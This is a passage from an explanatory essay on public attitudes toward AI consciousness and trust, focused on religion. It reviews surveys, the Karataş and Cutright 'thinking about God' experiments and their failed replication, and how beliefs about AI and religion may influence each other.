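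### What the public thinks about chatbots

The public is much more willing than those philosophers were to attribute experience to existing systems. Clara Colombatto and Steve Fleming surveyed 300 US residents about ChatGPT, and two-thirds thought such tools had some degree of consciousness, according to University of Waterloo's *Is AI conscious?* (2024). People who used them more often were more inclined to think so.

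The share of people who attribute experience to AI depends heavily on the question. Colombatto and Fleming counted anyone who saw at least some possibility of experience, including people who thought it very unlikely. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis and Ladak, 2024) reported a nationally representative survey with 3,500 responses from 2021 and 2023. In 2023, one in five US adults believed that some AI system was already sentient.

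About seven in ten US adults identify with a religion. If Colombatto and Fleming's figure holds for the whole country, more than a third of adults must be both religious and open to the idea that a chatbot feels something. Their churches may deny that chatbots have feelings, as the Vatican does, but many believers evidently don't base their views on official church documents.

In Anthis and Ladak's 2023 data, 63 percent of respondents supported banning AI smarter than humans. Only a fifth thought any AI was sentient, so most people who wanted a ban did not believe that machines were sentient yet. Ordinary people apparently see no contradiction in doubting that a machine has a mind and fearing what it might do, a combination Searle treated as a mistake.

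People also seem to separate intelligence from feeling when deciding what to trust. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) asked people to rate a model's mental capacities, then let them revise their own answers after seeing its advice. People who thought the model more intelligent followed its advice more, but those who thought it more capable of feeling did not, and if anything followed it less.

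Polls seldom report these views by religion, so there is little evidence on whether Catholics, evangelicals, Muslims and atheists differ on AGI or AI risk. There is some evidence about religious uses of AI. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 73 percent of US adults said that AI should play no role in advising people about their faith in God, which is a moral view about how AI should be used.

*In God We Trust In AI We Ask* (Zheng et al., 2026) reports that millions of people use chatbots presented as spiritual guides or even as gods, despite warnings from religious institutions. It also describes an AI "priest" on Catholic.com that lost its clerical title within two days of its launch, after a public backlash. The backlash shows that, although many people are willing to ask a machine about sin, some Catholics object strongly to a machine in a priest's role.

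### Does thinking about God make people trust AI?

Experiments can show more than polls because researchers randomly choose who is reminded of religion. Karataş and Cutright (2023) reported the best-known ones, eight preregistered experiments with 2,462 participants, in *Thinking about God increases acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making*. Unexpectedly, people who had been thinking about God were more willing than others to consider a recommendation from AI. The choices included movies, financial products, dental treatments and romantic partners, according to *Research Suggests Thinking About God Makes People More Likely to Trust AI*, from Duke University's Fuqua School of Business.

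Karataş and Cutright argued that thinking about God makes people feel small and reminds them that humans are fallible, so they rely less on human advice. They also found a link between religion and the use of robo-advisors, programs that recommend investments, in data on 53,563 people in 21 countries.

The experimental result has not held up well. *Does thinking about God increase acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making?* (Moore, Schroeder and colleagues, 2024) reports close replications of the five experiments that Karataş and Cutright had run online. None of the five effects differed statistically from zero. In the first four experiments, the effect sizes, measured as correlations, were 0.03, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.00, so each accounted for less than a thousandth of the variation in people's answers. FORRT, a group that promotes reproducible research, lists the study as a failed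 replication.

Karataş and Cutright argued in *Reply to Moore et al* (2024) that the effect depends on whether participants follow the instruction to think about God and on what they already think of AI. Both conditions are plausible, especially since public attitudes to AI changed quickly after ChatGPT appeared. But researchers can nearly always find a condition that might explain a failed replication, so both need a new test that specifies them in advance. Moore and colleagues did not repeat the other three experiments and could not say why the results differed.

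Other effects of religious reminders have also failed to replicate. A team reported in 2015 that reminders of God made people take more risks, with significant results in all nine of its studies. *Do Religious Primes Increase Risk Taking?* repeated two of those studies with 1,104 participants and found no such effect in any of four analyses. This is a reason to be skeptical of small experiments with religious reminders, including any future ones that suggest religion makes people distrust AI.

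The robo-advisor data do not depend on a brief reminder and may well show a real association. But religious people differ from others in age, income and where they live, any of which could affect how they invest. The same problem applies to Cutright's business advice, based on the research, that religious areas may be good places to introduce AI recommendations. It would be unwise to rely on that advice until someone has reproduced the effect.

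Even a reliable result would apply only to a narrow kind of trust. Someone can let a program choose a film without thinking it understands the plot, and can accept a program's investment advice while supporting a ban on superintelligence. A reminder that affects choices for a few minutes is also very different from a belief held since childhood.

### Which belief changes the other?

Beliefs about AI may also affect religion. *Exposure to automation explains religious declines* includes a preregistered experiment with 1,400 people of varied beliefs. The researchers randomly assigned them to read about three advances in AI or three in other sciences, matched by field. Those who read about AI then reported weaker religious conviction than the others. The effect was meant to be temporary, and the experiment doesn't show whether it lasted until the next day.

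If repeated exposure to AI has a lasting effect of the same kind, religious people could appear more doubtful about machines in a poll even if religion never caused anyone to doubt. Some people impressed by AI would have become less religious, leaving a higher share of doubters among those who stayed religious. A single poll cannot distinguish this from the usual explanation, that religion causes doubt, but surveying the same people every year could show which belief changed first.

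Surveys can't explain why a particular author doubted machines. Ross, a dualist, and Searle, an opponent of dualism, would both have said that the Chinese room does not understand, so a survey would record the same answer for each. Their published arguments show the difference. Authors' accounts of themselves also help, such as Penrose's recollection that he was an atheist when he first learned Gödel's theorem.

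There is least evidence on whether beliefs about souls and minds predict people's forecasts of AI's future abilities. None of the hundred questions in the PhilPapers Survey was about which tasks machines would be able to do. The experiments on God and AI measured whether people would accept an AI's recommendation, not what they expected AI to achieve.

The idea that religious people underestimate AI is only a guess without a study to test it, which would not be hard to run. Researchers could ask a large group about God, the soul and the mind, and also for dated predictions, such as whether a robot will be able to cook a meal in an unfamiliar kitchen by 2030. A few years later they could compare the predictions with what happened. They would have to allow for how much each person uses AI, since people who work with it every day have a better idea of what it can do, whatever they believe about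 souls.
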